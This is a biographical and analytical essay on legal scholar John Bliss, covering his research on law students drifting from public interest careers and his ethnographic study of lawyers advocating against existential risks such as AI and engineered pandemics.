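# John Bliss: from the sociology of lawyers to the study of AI safety

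## Who is John Bliss, and how did Bliss become a law professor who studies lawyers?

John Bliss is an associate professor at the University of Denver Sturm College of Law who studies lawyers as a sociologist would. He interviews and surveys them, reads their archives and spends time with them at work. According to his faculty profile, *John Bliss*, his research on legal careers ranges from the first year of law school to lawyers' role in social movements. Since 2021 he has concentrated on artificial intelligence.

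People who follow AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing grave harm, are most likely to know John Bliss from his article *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024). It presented the first empirical study of the lawyers and other legal advocates who work to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters, and who rank AI as the top danger. Bliss interviewed 53 people for the study and observed a small non-profit, the Legal Priorities Project, from the inside. His book on the wider movement is due from Stanford University Press in 2027. He is also a senior research affiliate at a think tank on AI and law. His recent work includes the question of how lawyers can help govern AI's "gravest risks", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Prof John Bliss*.

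Bliss, who has no degree in computing, came to AI safety through an earlier interest in what happens to idealistic people when they train as lawyers.

### Law school, from both sides

Bliss earned two bachelor's degrees from the University of Washington in 2004, one in anthropology and one in comparative history of ideas, according to the July 2026 CV published by the University of Denver Sturm College of Law. In 2010, Bliss earned a JD (juris doctor) from the University of California, Berkeley. American lawyers normally take this professional degree after a first degree in another subject.

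Law schools run clinics where students work on real cases under supervision. Bliss did a workers' rights clinic at the Legal Aid Society Employment Law Center and represented asylum seekers through the East Bay Sanctuary Covenant. He also worked on HIV, health and immigration matters as a summer associate at the East Bay Community Law Center. American lawyers would call all of this public interest work, and many students enter law school hoping to make a career of it.

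In *The Professional Identity* (2016), an article in The Practice for readers in the legal profession, Bliss writes that he began studying law students in 2008, two years before he received his JD. His first participants were second-year students at an unnamed leading law school with a liberal reputation. This pilot study grew into his doctoral dissertation.

Bliss (2015), in *The Dynamics of the Professional Self*, recalled that stories of law school as a boot camp first drew him to the topic. His example is *The Paper Chase*, a 1973 film in which a Harvard professor makes a first-year student stand up in front of the class and reprimands him for not having done the reading. The student goes back to the dormitory and vomits. Bliss came to suspect that such accounts overstate the classroom's effect on people, and he turned to what students go through outside it, especially when they look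 for jobs.

### A doctorate in "law and"

Bliss wrote the dissertation for a PhD in Jurisprudence and Social Policy, a programme inside Berkeley's law school that trains legal scholars. Julian Nyarko, who took the same degree, described it in a Stanford Engineering interview as "basically a PhD where you do law and" a second discipline, which in Nyarko's case was economics.

UC Berkeley's Jurisprudence and Social Policy programme is meant to apply the social sciences and humanities to legal ideas, institutions and policies, according to the university's 2022–23 guide. Its teachers come from economics, history, philosophy, political science, psychology and sociology. Applicants do not need a JD, and the programme does not award one. Students who want both a PhD and a JD must apply for each, and admission to one does not guarantee admission to the other. The PhD normally takes about five years,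 and the two degrees together take at least a year more.

Bliss's doctoral programme required less legal doctrine than a JD. The first year of a JD is nearly all doctrine, which means the rules of contract, property, criminal law and other fields, and how to argue from them. In 2014–15, while Bliss was a doctoral student, UC Berkeley required its PhD candidates to take only two courses in basic law. They also took three foundation seminars, from a list of seven that paired law with economics, sociology, political science, philosophy or history, and two more advanced seminars. The other required courses were introductory statistics, research methods and legal research. By 2022–23 UC Berkeley had cut the doctrinal requirement to a single course. The university describes the programme as the first of its kind in North America.

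These two kinds of training lead people to ask different questions about the same thing, such as a lawyer's duty to a client. On the standard American view, lawyers must press hard for what the client wants and set aside some of their own moral and political convictions. A doctrinal scholar asks what this duty requires, such as whether a lawyer may drop a client for reasons of conscience or must keep quiet about a client's plan to mislead a buyer. The scholar finds the answers by correctly interpreting statutes, court decisions and the profession's codes of conduct.

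Socio-legal research uses the methods of the social sciences to study law and lawyers. A socio-legal scholar who looks at the same duty asks how lawyers respond to it and how it affects them. For example, the scholar might ask whether lawyers in large firms really set their convictions aside, whether this troubles them, and whether it troubles them less after a few years. The answers aren't in any statute, so someone has to ask lawyers, preferably more than once.

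Legal theorists had been arguing about the duty for decades with little such evidence. Defenders of the detached role hold that it stops lawyers from imposing their own values on clients, and that lawyers can take honest pride in serving people without judging them. Critics reply that it produces amoral technicians whose moral judgment weakens from disuse, and some doubt whether a good lawyer can be a good person. The dispute depends partly on how lawyers in fact experience the gap between the job and the rest of themselves. Norman Spaulding, a legal scholar who defended the detached role, conceded in 2003 that nobody had examined this systematically.

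Bliss took the concession as an invitation, and he had a model in Elizabeth Mertz's *The Language of Law School* (2007), which had been assigned in three of his early graduate seminars. The book is a close study of how first-year teaching gets students to put aside their moral and emotional reactions to a case. Calvin Morrill, a Berkeley professor who works on organisations, culture and social movements, chaired Bliss's dissertation committee. The dissertation's full title is *The Dynamics of the Professional Self: Findings from Law School and Early Law Careers*. Berkeley's repository dates it to 2015, but the title page is dated "Spring 2016", which matches the degree date on his CV.

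### What an ethnographer does

Most of the dissertation's evidence comes from 153 interviews with three cohorts of students. Some comes from ethnography, in which a researcher joins a group for a time and records how its members act and talk. The method is closely associated with anthropology, so Bliss had presumably encountered it in his first degree.

Bliss studied the hiring week held late each summer, when more than 200 large corporate law firms took over a hotel near the campus to interview students about to start their second year. Hotel staff put the beds away so the bedrooms could serve as offices. A student might have 20 or more short interviews that week. Bliss took notes for several days in the "green room", where students waited between appointments. They talked like actors, about stage fright and callbacks, and stood alone in badly lit corridors, murmuring answers to themselves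 before knocking. One told Bliss that he had largely lied to the interviewers and hidden serious doubts about working in corporate law.

A questionnaire could have shown how many students went on to join large firms. It would probably have missed that students competing for the same jobs were coaching and comforting one another, because nobody would have thought to ask. But an ethnographer sees only one place, and from one person's perspective. Bliss acknowledged that his findings at this school do not hold for all law schools, and he offered them as a source of hypotheses for others to test.

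### Harvard and Denver

From 2016 to 2018 Bliss was a postdoctoral fellow at the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. Denver then hired him as an assistant professor and promoted him to associate professor in 2024. He still held that rank at the start of December 2026, though the Center's profile page lists him as an assistant professor. He has been affiliate faculty at Harvard since 2018 and was a visiting researcher there twice, in the animal law programme in spring 2022 and at the Center on the Legal Profession in 2022–23. During the 2022–23 visit he also held Denver's Hughes-Ruud Research Professorship, which funded the study behind *Existential Advocacy*.

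His research on students also influenced his teaching. Bliss argues that first-year courses should do more for students who want public interest careers, and since 2019 he has co-directed a programme for such students at Denver, now with Alexi Freeman. He has regularly taught property and the legal profession, and more recently AI.

Walters (2024) asked Bliss in *A Conversation with John Bliss* whether AI was a change of subject for him. He answered that it was a pivot, because the times are "transformative", but that in some respects it was not. He said he was still looking at how lawyers can do the most good, and at how their role both opens up possibilities and limits them.

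### Lawyers with a cause

That interest in doing good through law has its own field of study. Social-change lawyering is legal work that aims to advance a cause or movement as well as to serve a client. For example, a lawyer might fight a tenant's eviction both to help the tenant and because a win would change the rules for every tenant in the city. Some scholars use the term "cause lawyers" for lawyers who reject professional detachment and openly bring their political values to the job.

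Bliss organises his study of AI safety advocates around efficacy and accountability, two questions that all lawyers who work for a cause face. Efficacy is whether a lawsuit or bill will achieve anything for the cause. Accountability is whether members of a group can object when a lawyer who claims to act for them misjudges what they want or simply prefers something else. Tenants, for example, can complain at a meeting, but the advocates in *Existential Advocacy* speak for people who do not exist yet. One of them told Bliss that future generations "don't get to chime in."

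These advocates want to prevent existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of a worthwhile human future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Toby Ord, a fellow philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, defined it in *The Precipice* (2020) through the destruction of humanity's "long-term potential". Bostrom and a co-editor counted any event that kills 10 million people as a global catastrophe, but because an existential catastrophe must be permanent, such an event is not one if the survivors can rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if it left most people alive.

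Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He considered AI the largest risk, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics at one in thirty. He put nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each, since both could do terrible damage and still leave enough people to recover. Ord concedes that these numbers are highly speculative, but defends them as a way to compare threats, which vague words like "unlikely" do not allow. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher concerned with the long-term future, suggested a much lower total, probably below one per cent.

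Bostrom also argued that people usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an extinction. This matters for lawyers because courts, too, mostly act after someone has suffered harm. Advocates in this field therefore need law that addresses unprecedented events before they happen.

Much of the money and thinking behind this work comes from Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where effort or money does the most good. Its followers compare causes by how much is at stake, how few people already work on them and how much extra effort would help. By these criteria, a small chance of an enormous loss can take priority over a smaller harm that is certain. People can therefore support work on existential risk without thinking catastrophe is probable, and none of the advocates Bliss met claimed the world was highly likely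 to end soon.

Critics object that this reasoning draws attention away from people suffering now and towards the fantasies of billionaire donors. This criticism grew in late 2022 with the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. He had pledged much of his fortune, once worth $29 billion, to reducing existential risk. A jury later convicted him of fraud and conspiracy. By late 2022 Bliss was well into his study, and had given a talk on it in Hamburg that June.

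## What did Bliss find about lawyers before turning to AI?

Bliss's early research on idealistic law students led to two main articles. *Divided Selves* (2017) examines how closely students identify with being lawyers as they get nearer to practicing. *From Idealists to Hired Guns?* (2018) examines when and why so many of them give up on public interest careers.

Both articles draw on the interviews from his dissertation. Bliss followed 66 students from 2008 to 2014. Most had volunteered after an announcement in class. By their second year, 21 were heading for large corporate firms, as they had planned from the start. Another 19 had wanted public interest work and still did. Bliss counted government jobs as public interest work because many of his students came to see them that way. The other main group, 18 students, had wanted public interest work but accepted internships at large firms,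 which usually lead to permanent jobs. No students switched from planning on large firms to pursuing public interest work.

Researchers use the term "public interest drift" for the tendency of students who enter law school wanting public interest careers to turn to other work, often in large firms. Bliss wanted to find out what drift is like for the students who go through it. His numbers can't show how common it is, because he relied on volunteers and picked a few students to balance the groups by gender.

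### Keeping the job at a distance

*Divided Selves* borrows the idea of role distancing from the sociologist Erving Goffman. People distance themselves from a role when they perform it but keep it separate from their sense of who they are. The opposite is to embrace a role, so that doing the job feels like being oneself.

One student, whom Bliss calls David, entered law school committed to human rights law and then accepted an internship at a large firm. He told Bliss that he felt he was playing a part and would go on playing it during working hours for a year or two. This didn't bother him much, because it meant the job wasn't changing who he was. Later in the same interview, he said it made him sad to think he had chosen the firm out of fear.

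To compare students, Bliss devised an exercise he calls identity mapping. According to his dissertation, he gave each student a sheet of paper with a large circle representing the student's identity. The student drew smaller circles inside it for the roles in their life, such as daughter, Catholic or activist, with the most important ones nearest the centre. The only role Bliss required was the lawyer they expected to become. Bliss and the student then discussed the map for 15 to 30 minutes.

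Bliss collected 99 maps. He measured how far each role lay from the centre and averaged the distances for the 36 students who had drawn maps in both their first and second years. The sample was small, and only 11 of the students had drifted, so the conversations about the maps are better evidence than the measurements.

Students who stuck with public interest work put the lawyer role near the centre in both years. Laura, who hoped to work on death penalty appeals or defend people too poor to hire a lawyer, drew "good advocate" in a cluster with her faith, family and Latina identity. In the maps drawn by these public interest students, 28 per cent of all roles touched or overlapped another role, compared with 15 per cent for students who had always wanted a firm job and 9 per cent for those who had drifted away from public interest work. Several of the public interest students avoided the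 word "lawyer", and some drew "law" as a separate circle at the far edge, where they also tended to put "law student".

Among students who had always wanted a firm job, the lawyer role moved towards the edge of their identity maps between the first and second years. Sam, a former Marine, said the military had been his whole identity while he served, but he put "lawyer" at the edge of his map because he had come to law school to get a job. The distance troubled few of these students. One said that you should never sell your soul, but you can rent it out for a couple of years. Several women and two men kept the role at the edge because they planned to have children and feared that work would take over.

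The students who drifted began with maps like Laura's and ended with the lawyer role at the edge, like Sam, but they were much less comfortable about it. Bliss's article for The Practice includes the map of a student called Sara, who drew "Big Law Firm Job" completely outside the circle and put the civil rights job she hoped to have later closer in. Many others like her said they felt like frauds.

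Norman Spaulding, the defender of the detached lawyer, had theorised that lawyers might embrace the role, keep a harmless distance from it, or keep a distance that harms them. Bliss found that his three groups roughly matched these possibilities. He doesn't think distance is bad in itself. Many lawyers leave large firms within a few years, and leaving may be easier for those who never made the job part of their identity. He also cites research on priests who identified so completely with their work that they later had to pull back. He worries more about the effect on the public. Large firms do much of the country's free legal work and help fund public interest organisations, and lawyers who keep their politics separate from their profession may care less about either.

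Bliss suspects that a lawyer's current job affects this distance more than law school does. Three students who had drifted went into public interest work after all when firms deferred or withdrew their offers in the recession. Students in this position often identified closely with being a lawyer again. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because Bliss has no maps from before the change. These students were in the earliest cohort, which drew no maps until after graduation.

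### How an idealist ends up at a firm

Long before Bliss studied the subject, surveys had found law students drifting away from public interest careers. At Harvard, Robert Granfield reported that 70 per cent of new law students preferred such careers, but by the third year only 2 per cent planned to take what he counted as public interest jobs. In *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice*, Erlanger and colleagues (1996) studied the University of Wisconsin's class of 1976. Over half had been interested in public interest law before starting law school, but 13 per cent took a job in legal aid, public defence or a non-profit.

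Statistical studies have repeatedly failed to find a strong link between how much students owe and which jobs they choose, though students often blame debt. The pay gap between firms and public interest employers seems to matter more, but not enough to explain why so many students drift away from public interest work. Most scholars therefore blamed the first-year classroom and its training in detachment. A few sceptics thought there was little drift to explain. In their view, students who wanted money all along claim to be idealists because it sounds better and may help them get into law school.

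Bliss disagreed with both camps. He found that most of the students who drifted had meant what they said but had never been as sure as they sounded.

A typical student in his account arrives wanting to help people but has little idea which job would do it. In the first weeks, the student joins a small group of like-minded friends, usually three to seven people, who look down on classmates bound for "corporate" work. Students have to sound certain to belong to the group. One student who admitted being tempted by a large firm was told not to worry, because he wasn't that kind of person. Lawyers who spoke at careers events added to the pressure, and some warned that time at a firm would look like a lack of commitment. So students hid their doubts from friends and teachers. Several told Bliss that his interviews felt like therapy.

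Most of these students spend their first summer at a public interest organisation or in government, and most enjoy it. The large firms start hiring at the end of that summer, while public interest employers generally wait until the third year or later. Many public interest employers also expect new lawyers to win their own funding through competitive fellowships, which last a year or two and often don't lead to a permanent job. Students must therefore decide whether to pass up a well-paid job at least a year before they know whether they will get a public interest job.

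The choice was harder for students who had debts or whose parents needed money. The federal government forgives the loans of people who spend ten years in public service, but many students weren't ready to commit that long to a field they barely knew. One said that hoping for a good non-profit job during the recession was like hoping to play major-league baseball. So students applied to the firms, mainly to keep the option open. Most still thought badly of corporate law at this point, which is Bliss's main reason for doubting that their classes had converted them.

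The interviews with firms had a larger effect. Students who expected the firms' lawyers to be "soulless" found them friendly, funny and often liberal. The students also had to explain why they wanted to join a firm when their résumés were full of public interest work, and they kept giving the same explanation. One student claimed an interest in litigation because he thought firms wanted to hear it. "But because I was saying it so much I started to believe it," he told Bliss.

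Bliss explains this with the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people who are unsure of their own attitudes work them out partly by watching what they do, much as a stranger would. A student who keeps putting on a suit and praising law firms may conclude that firms aren't so bad. Nearly all of the students whose attitudes had shifted this far accepted the offers they received.

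By the following spring, many of the students were calling themselves sellouts. Two classmates who saw one of them in a suit told him they had just lost a bet that he would never apply. Psychologists call the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs cognitive dissonance. Earlier researchers thought law students got rid of it by persuading themselves that firm work was fine, but Bliss found that they often failed to convince themselves. One student said that everyone deserves a defence, even corporations, then admitted this was probably an excuse.

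Nearly all planned to return to public interest work after a few years, but a national study called After the JD suggests that few do. Of lawyers who worked at the largest firms two or three years after graduating, 7.2 per cent were in public interest work in their twelfth year of practice. That figure includes lawyers who had never meant to leave the firms, so the rate among Bliss's students could be higher.

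### What the study leaves open

Bliss makes a good case that the hiring season matters, but a weaker one that the classroom doesn't. He held his first-year interviews early in the spring, after students had finished a full term, so he would have missed any change during that term. He also met the earliest cohort only in their second year, so he had heard from just 11 of the 18 drifting students before they applied to firms. Bliss acknowledges that he concentrated on life outside the classroom and can't say how first-year teaching prepares students for what follows.

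He also concedes that he can't clearly distinguish the idealists who drifted from those who didn't. Students who skipped the firm interviews often described the same doubts and called it a close decision. One envied the friends whom firms were taking out to dinner. The study is better at explaining how a student gets to a firm than why one student went and a friend didn't. The Wisconsin study helps somewhat, since it found that the best predictors of who took a less conventional job were a student's politics and whether they had joined a social action law programme.

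Bliss proposed that large firms recruit a term later, so students would have more time to explore other work first. He also wanted law schools to teach first-year students about legal careers. Some of those who still chose firms might then see public service as part of their job there. He used the term "professional identity drift" for how firm-bound students stop seeing personal or civic meaning in their work, and he considered this as serious a problem as the choice of employer.

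Scott Cummings, a legal scholar who works on public interest lawyering, reviewed the study in December 2019 for Jotwell, a site where academics recommend recent work they admire. He had also commented on an earlier draft, so his praise is unsurprising. He thought Bliss had overturned the conventional wisdom about drift, and his doubts were mostly about the remedies.

Cummings wrote that students notoriously dislike courses on the legal profession, and few schools had tried teaching one in the first year. Nobody had systematically studied the results. Bliss's best example was the University of California, Irvine, which has such a course. Its students reported feeling better prepared than average for their job search, but that comparison can't show that the course was the reason.

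Cummings also pointed out that taking a firm job to be safe is an option mainly for students at elite schools. Many students elsewhere take public sector jobs because large firms won't hire them. He wanted to know more about race and gender, on which Bliss had said little. He also saw a conflict within the proposals, because tight groups of idealistic friends help students stick with public interest work, but their members are the least likely to accept that a corporate lawyer can serve the public too.

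The most awkward objection is that if public interest employers can hire only so many lawyers, persuading more students to apply will mostly produce more disappointed applicants. Bliss recognised this risk in the article and replied that legal aid groups would gain from a stronger choice of candidates, and that some graduates would start their own practices in places that lack lawyers. Neither would help most of the extra applicants if funding stayed the same.

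### From students to movements

Bliss then extended his research to China. *Becoming Global Lawyers?* (2021) compares the United States and China on civic professionalism, the idea that lawyers have duties to the public as well as to their clients. He used Mandarin to study the Chinese lawyers in training, according to his University of Denver Sturm College of Law profile.

Bliss also moved from studying people who hoped to change society through law to studying people who had tried. He calls this subject legal mobilisation, the process by which a movement turns to lawyers and legal strategies. *Rebellious Lawyers for Fair Housing* (2021) examines the early campaign against housing segregation by the NAACP, the civil rights organisation founded in 1909. The campaign's best-known victory was in 1917, when the Supreme Court struck down a Louisville law that stopped Black people from moving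 into homes on mostly white blocks. The word "rebellious" recalls the legal scholar Gerald López, who used it for lawyers who treat the communities they serve as partners. In his subtitle, Bliss credits the early NAACP with a "lost scientific model", and he later studied AI safety advocates who also try to be scientific about how they pursue their cause.

Bliss has also written *The Animal Lawyer* with Justin Marceau and Kristen Stilt. The book, about lawyers in the animal rights movement, is forthcoming from Oxford University Press, according to the CV published by the University of Denver Sturm College of Law.

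Bliss has applied his findings on students in the 1L Public Good Program, which he co-directs at Denver ("1L" means the first year of law school). At schools like the one he studied, large firms start recruiting students the following year. Robert Stover documented drift among Denver's own law students in a book published in 1989. In his survey, 33 per cent planned public interest careers in their first year, and about 17 per cent did by their third.

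## How did Bliss come to study AI safety lawyers, and what did the study find?

Bliss's faculty profile dates his turn to AI to 2021, but his records from the time suggest that he turned first to existential risk in general and AI became the main subject later. In 2021 he began an ethnography of the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), a young non-profit that looked for ways to protect future generations through law. In a CV from November 2022, Bliss (2022) listed seven talks on the study that year under the title "Existential Advocacy" and didn't mention AI. In his latest CV, Bliss (2026) lists talks from the same year under the published article's longer title, which adds "Lawyering for AI Safety and the Future of Humanity".

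The abstract changed in the same direction. In the 2022 draft, as reproduced in an online bibliography, Bliss described a "year-long" study and named no particular danger. In the published abstract, he names AI and engineered pandemics and acknowledges critics who say the movement draws attention away from present injustice. By then the research had lasted three years. In the meantime, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Bankman-Fried's company had collapsed, and Bliss counts both among the events that pushed existential risk into public debate. Both versions include the main finding, a distinct way of choosing legal work by its expected impact.

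None of this explains what drew Bliss to the subject. McGill EA x Law, a McGill University group that hosted him in January 2023, published a summary of his talk, which he reviewed, but it gives no personal motive. New Legal Realism, which interviewed him for a podcast that December, introduced his work on future generations as a case of movement lawyering, alongside fair housing and animal rights. That fits his comment to Walters that he was still studying how lawyers can do the most good. It also fits his request to LPP, in which he told members that he wanted to contribute to socio-legal theory, compare them with the civil rights and animal protection movements, and give them feedback.

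### Inside the Legal Priorities Project

Students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded LPP in 2020. The idea came from an effective altruism group at the school two years earlier, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*. LPP wrote a research agenda and ran summer fellowships in its first year, and began advising on policy in its second. While Bliss was observing it, LPP hired a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer to plan lawsuits. That team later spent more time on proposed laws and regulations.

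LPP has since become the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* traces the institute's roots to LPP and describes how its founders explored problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design before they concentrated on AI. Christoph Winter, a co-founder who gave Bliss access to LPP, directs the institute. Its recent work includes research on AI systems that obey the law and a commentary on the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI (LawAI, 2026).

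Bliss spent five months in 2021 and 2022 observing LPP, mostly by video, and sat in on 59 meetings. About a dozen people usually attended the all-staff meetings. He also read internal documents. Over three years, he attended more than 20 conferences and workshops and interviewed 53 people, who worked full-time for 18 organisations and lived on every continent except Antarctica. He asked each of them how they had come to care about existential risk, what their organisation was like and which legal strategies they favoured.

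After the five months of observation, Bliss kept going to LPP's meetings and contributed to its discussions of strategy, and in 2022–23 he was a senior research fellow there. His 2022 CV lists two unfinished projects with Winter and others, one of them called "Litigating for the Long-Term Future". LPP's annual report for 2022 included among its research questions what advocates against existential risk can learn from leading models of social change, which is much the same question Bliss studied.

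In the article, Bliss says that he became a participant, that he generally agrees existential risk matters, and that his good relations with the group probably influenced some of his interpretations. He doesn't mention the fellowship or the joint projects. He argues that the group's habit of inviting criticism reduces the risk of his portraying it too favourably. This offers limited reassurance, because the group's openness to criticism is one of his findings, and friendship could have led him to overrate it. A better reason to trust the article is that it contains plenty of material the group's critics could use.

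### How the advocates choose what to work on

Lawyers usually come to a cause through their own background and beliefs, or because a community asks for help. The advocates in this study try to begin without one. Bliss calls their procedure the "priorities methodology" and traces it to Effective Altruism.

The procedure starts from a moral aim, such as improving wellbeing or reducing suffering. Many of the people Bliss met talked like utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on overall wellbeing. But most hesitated to accept the whole doctrine, and some called themselves "2/3 utilitarian".

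They then compare causes by Effective Altruism's three criteria of importance, neglect and tractability. Neglect matters because extra help usually achieves less once a cause is crowded. A problem counts as tractable only if effort can reduce it without doing comparable harm elsewhere.

Early in the study, LPP focused on engineered pandemics because of these criteria. An engineered disease could kill enormous numbers of people, governments were paying little attention, and there was some evidence that lawsuits could curb unsafe laboratories. LPP's members thought AI was just as dangerous and as neglected, but they saw less that lawyers could do about it. When new opportunities for legal and political action appeared, they moved to AI. They made such decisions in long discussions at what they called "theory of change retreats", and Bliss attended one that lasted three days.

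The example also shows how much judgment the method leaves to its users. The political attention made AI more tractable but less neglected, which strengthened the case for working on it by one criterion and weakened it by the other. Bliss doesn't report how LPP weighed the two criteria.

After choosing a cause, the advocates work backward from the goal. LPP mapped the steps needed to reach a world in which humanity's long-term potential is safe, a goal LPP itself called "far too vague to guide our decision-making" in its report. On one path, policymakers would need to know and value research on existential risk. For that to happen, LPP would need to build relationships with them and encourage its affiliates to take policy jobs, and before that it would need contacts at organisations already lobbying. If the goal changes, the advocates may all have to change their daily work too.

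Finally, the advocates compare each possible action with its alternatives, including doing nothing. LPP debated at length whether to comment on a planned United Nations declaration on future generations. Its members asked whether the text would turn out the same without them and what else they could do with the time. An internal report on litigation included a similar question, whether a legislature would take up an issue anyway.

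This openness extends to the law itself. Scholars have long accused activist lawyers of believing in a "myth of rights", the idea that winning in court is enough to change society. Until recently, Effective Altruists had the opposite prejudice, which one participant summed up as "litigation is useless, law is useless." They had advised law students to take well-paid jobs and donate the money. LPP settled on integrated advocacy, which combines litigation with legislation, organising and work on public opinion. Its members thought even a lost case could be useful if it taught the public about a danger or attracted funding.

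Few public interest lawyers are this systematic. Bliss cites a 2008 study by the legal scholar Deborah Rhode, who found that 14 per cent of public interest law organisations used extensive formal processes to make decisions. But a careful process can still lead to poor choices, and in this field it is unusually hard to tell whether it has. One participant said that cutting the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 10 per cent would be a major win, but nobody could observe such a change. Bliss reports that the advocates played a leading part in many policy efforts, but he describes few of them in detail to protect confidentiality, so readers learn much more about how the group makes decisions than about what those decisions achieved.

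His survey of those policy efforts describes them as they stood in early 2024. He listed a December 2022 American law that required federal agencies to assess existential risk, President Biden's executive order on AI, and new AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain. He also noted that the average prediction on one forecasting site for the arrival of human-level AI had moved from 2057 to 2031 in about a year. The survey is best read now as evidence of why lawyers had begun to think AI was a problem they could do something about.

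### Answering to people who do not exist yet

At one LPP meeting, Bliss suggested names for the kind of accountability these advocates could have. His first was "first-principle accountability", to stress their moral commitments, but members thought it left out their method. He also suggested "astronomical value accountability", because future people could outnumber the living many times over. Members disliked this even more because it seemed to commit them to strong longtermism, the view that the most important thing about our actions today is their effect on the far future. Most of them had doubts about that view.

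One member proposed "internal accountability". Since future people can't complain, the advocates would have to rely on the integrity of their own moral reasoning. Others denied that they represented future generations at all, because a representative must be able to hear from the people they represent. Their caution seems right, because advocates who check their own work are unlikely to catch a mistake they all share.

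They thought that future people, like everyone, would need to survive and have a basic level of wellbeing. They also thought future people would want optionality, their term for avoiding irreversible changes so that later generations can make their own choices. LawAI has a related theme for 2026, "radical optionality", which means keeping policy flexible while the course of AI is uncertain.

Both ideas work best for disasters that leave survivors, because people living under a permanent tyranny would presumably want more choices, while people who are never born don't want anything. Many participants replied that extinction would be a great loss if the existence of future people has any real value, because there could be so many of them. Philosophers disagree about whether it has such value, and Bliss leaves that debate aside.

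Living clients present a more familiar problem, because a lawsuit that LPP chose for its effect on the distant future might do little for the plaintiff or even harm them. An internal report warned against overriding clients, as lawyers had done in some civil rights cases.

The advocates also disagreed about how much they owe to everyone else alive today. One thought it "almost irresponsible" to follow the present generation's values, since people tend to ignore unlikely disasters and distant descendants. Most thought they should also be accountable to people alive today. Several reminded themselves that the $5,000 spent on an event about the future could instead save a child from a preventable disease.

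Critics who call the whole cause a distraction start from the same trade-off. One participant said lawmakers ask why they should worry about extinction when there are "crocodiles closer to the boat". Participants answered that an existential catastrophe would also kill or impoverish people alive now, probably the poorest first, and that the same precautions would help against smaller disasters. Bliss adds that global health and poverty still received the most money within Effective Altruism. One advocate worked on the long-term future but gave to global poverty projects because "my heart is there".

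These answers show that the advocates care about present suffering, but not that they spend their working hours well, which is what the critics dispute. The argument about smaller disasters is strong for pandemics, because safer laboratories protect people immediately. But if the benefit to living people justifies the work, it has to be judged against malaria nets by the usual standards.

Participants told Bliss that some diplomats from poorer countries resist proposals on existential risk, partly because they distrust the rich countries where the idea began. LPP responded by supporting new groups in those poorer countries. A Kenyan member ran an 11-week fellowship for about 60 law students in Nairobi, some of whom at first found concern for the far future "almost ridiculous" next to hunger and corruption. By the end, the students rated people in the far future as the most deserving cause.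 However, the man who ran the fellowship also ran the survey, so the students may have known which answer he hoped for.

Bliss concedes that the advocates are disproportionately white, male and elite educated. He gives no demographic breakdown for the people he interviewed, but in a 2020 survey of the wider Effective Altruism movement, about 71 per cent were men and 76 per cent identified only as white. He accepts that privilege may help explain why the advocates attend more to future people than to present oppression, and perhaps also why they prefer cool reasoning to strong feeling. He proposes bringing in more people, especially those who have lived through injustice. LPP was already diverse by nationality, but lawyers from many countries can still have similar schooling and blind spots. Newcomers would change the group's priorities only if they had a say in setting them.

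### Four norms

The method is demanding, but Bliss found that the advocates kept closely to four norms that supported it in daily life.

The advocates were expected to be uncertain. They debated at length whether existential risk mattered at all, and one said that anyone who seemed too sure would be "greeted with suspicion". This was nearly the reverse of what Bliss had found among idealistic law students, who had to sound certain for their friends to accept them. But the advocates stopped expressing doubt when they met policymakers, who didn't like it. Some also complained that too much doubt made it hard to stick to a plan.

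The second norm was deliberation. Participants distrusted strong emotions because they thought feelings would pull them towards familiar problems. Some noticed a "missing mood" in themselves, since they worried about billions of future lives without feeling much. One who had worked in animal welfare remembered that colleagues there would often "cry together" in meetings.

Bliss named the third norm "supportive dissent". Members would propose a round of counterarguments in the middle of a meeting, and some organisations in the field gave prizes for the best criticism of their views. Bliss thought members questioned their assumptions far more than academics do. They were also very kind to one another. LPP's weekly meetings opened with personal news and thanks, and colleagues sent applauding emojis as people spoke. One participant worried that the group might be "too nice" for real disagreement.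 Some commentators, including the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, have argued that the field is unwelcoming to some objections. It would be hard to rule this out by observing staff meetings, because people put off by the field would probably not be there.

The last norm was a weak group identity. Even full-time staff hesitated to call themselves Effective Altruists or longtermists, because they feared loyalty to a group would make them conform. "We unite around our epistemic norms," one said, meaning their shared standards for deciding what to believe. Bliss had expected them to look down on people with other priorities and was surprised at how rarely they did.

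In 2004 Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, blamed the legal profession's neglect of catastrophes on its lack of scientific method. He said lawyers assume whatever helps the client and then argue for it, and he hoped law schools would recruit more scientists. Bliss thinks these norms made the existential advocates the kind of lawyers Posner wanted, although most of them had no scientific training and learned to think this way from Effective Altruism.

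### Why the method makes it hard to build a movement

Scholars of social change mostly advise lawyers to join or build a broad movement. They often cite the campaign for same-sex marriage, in which lawyers helped run local campaigns to win over the public. This may have made it easier for judges to rule in their favour and for people to accept the rulings. A large membership can also tell its lawyers when they are wrong, a check the existential advocates lack.

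Bliss mainly argues that the advocates' norms are almost exactly the opposite of those that build a mass movement. People join movements that are sure of themselves, stir strong feelings and offer a sense of belonging, often against a clear enemy. One participant had found all of this at protests for criminal justice reform and missed the "warm glow", but was glad to find more careful reasoning among the advocates. The advocates may lose the habits that keep them focused on unlikely disasters if they recruit widely, but they may lack both political force and legitimacy if they stay small.

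The argument is persuasive for the advocates Bliss studied, but it doesn't show that a mass movement against these risks must give up careful reasoning. Different organisations could do different jobs, as they do in other causes. Social Change Lab, a research non-profit, had already recommended setting up protest groups, and a small movement had begun protesting over AI in 2023.

Most participants didn't want to frighten people, because they thought doing so would draw attention to smaller and nearer dangers. The McGill EA x Law summary of the 2023 talk, however, lists emotional appeals, especially to fear, among the tactics Effective Altruists could use, though it rules out certainty and strong identity. In the article, Bliss mentions appeals to fear as a possibility without endorsing them.

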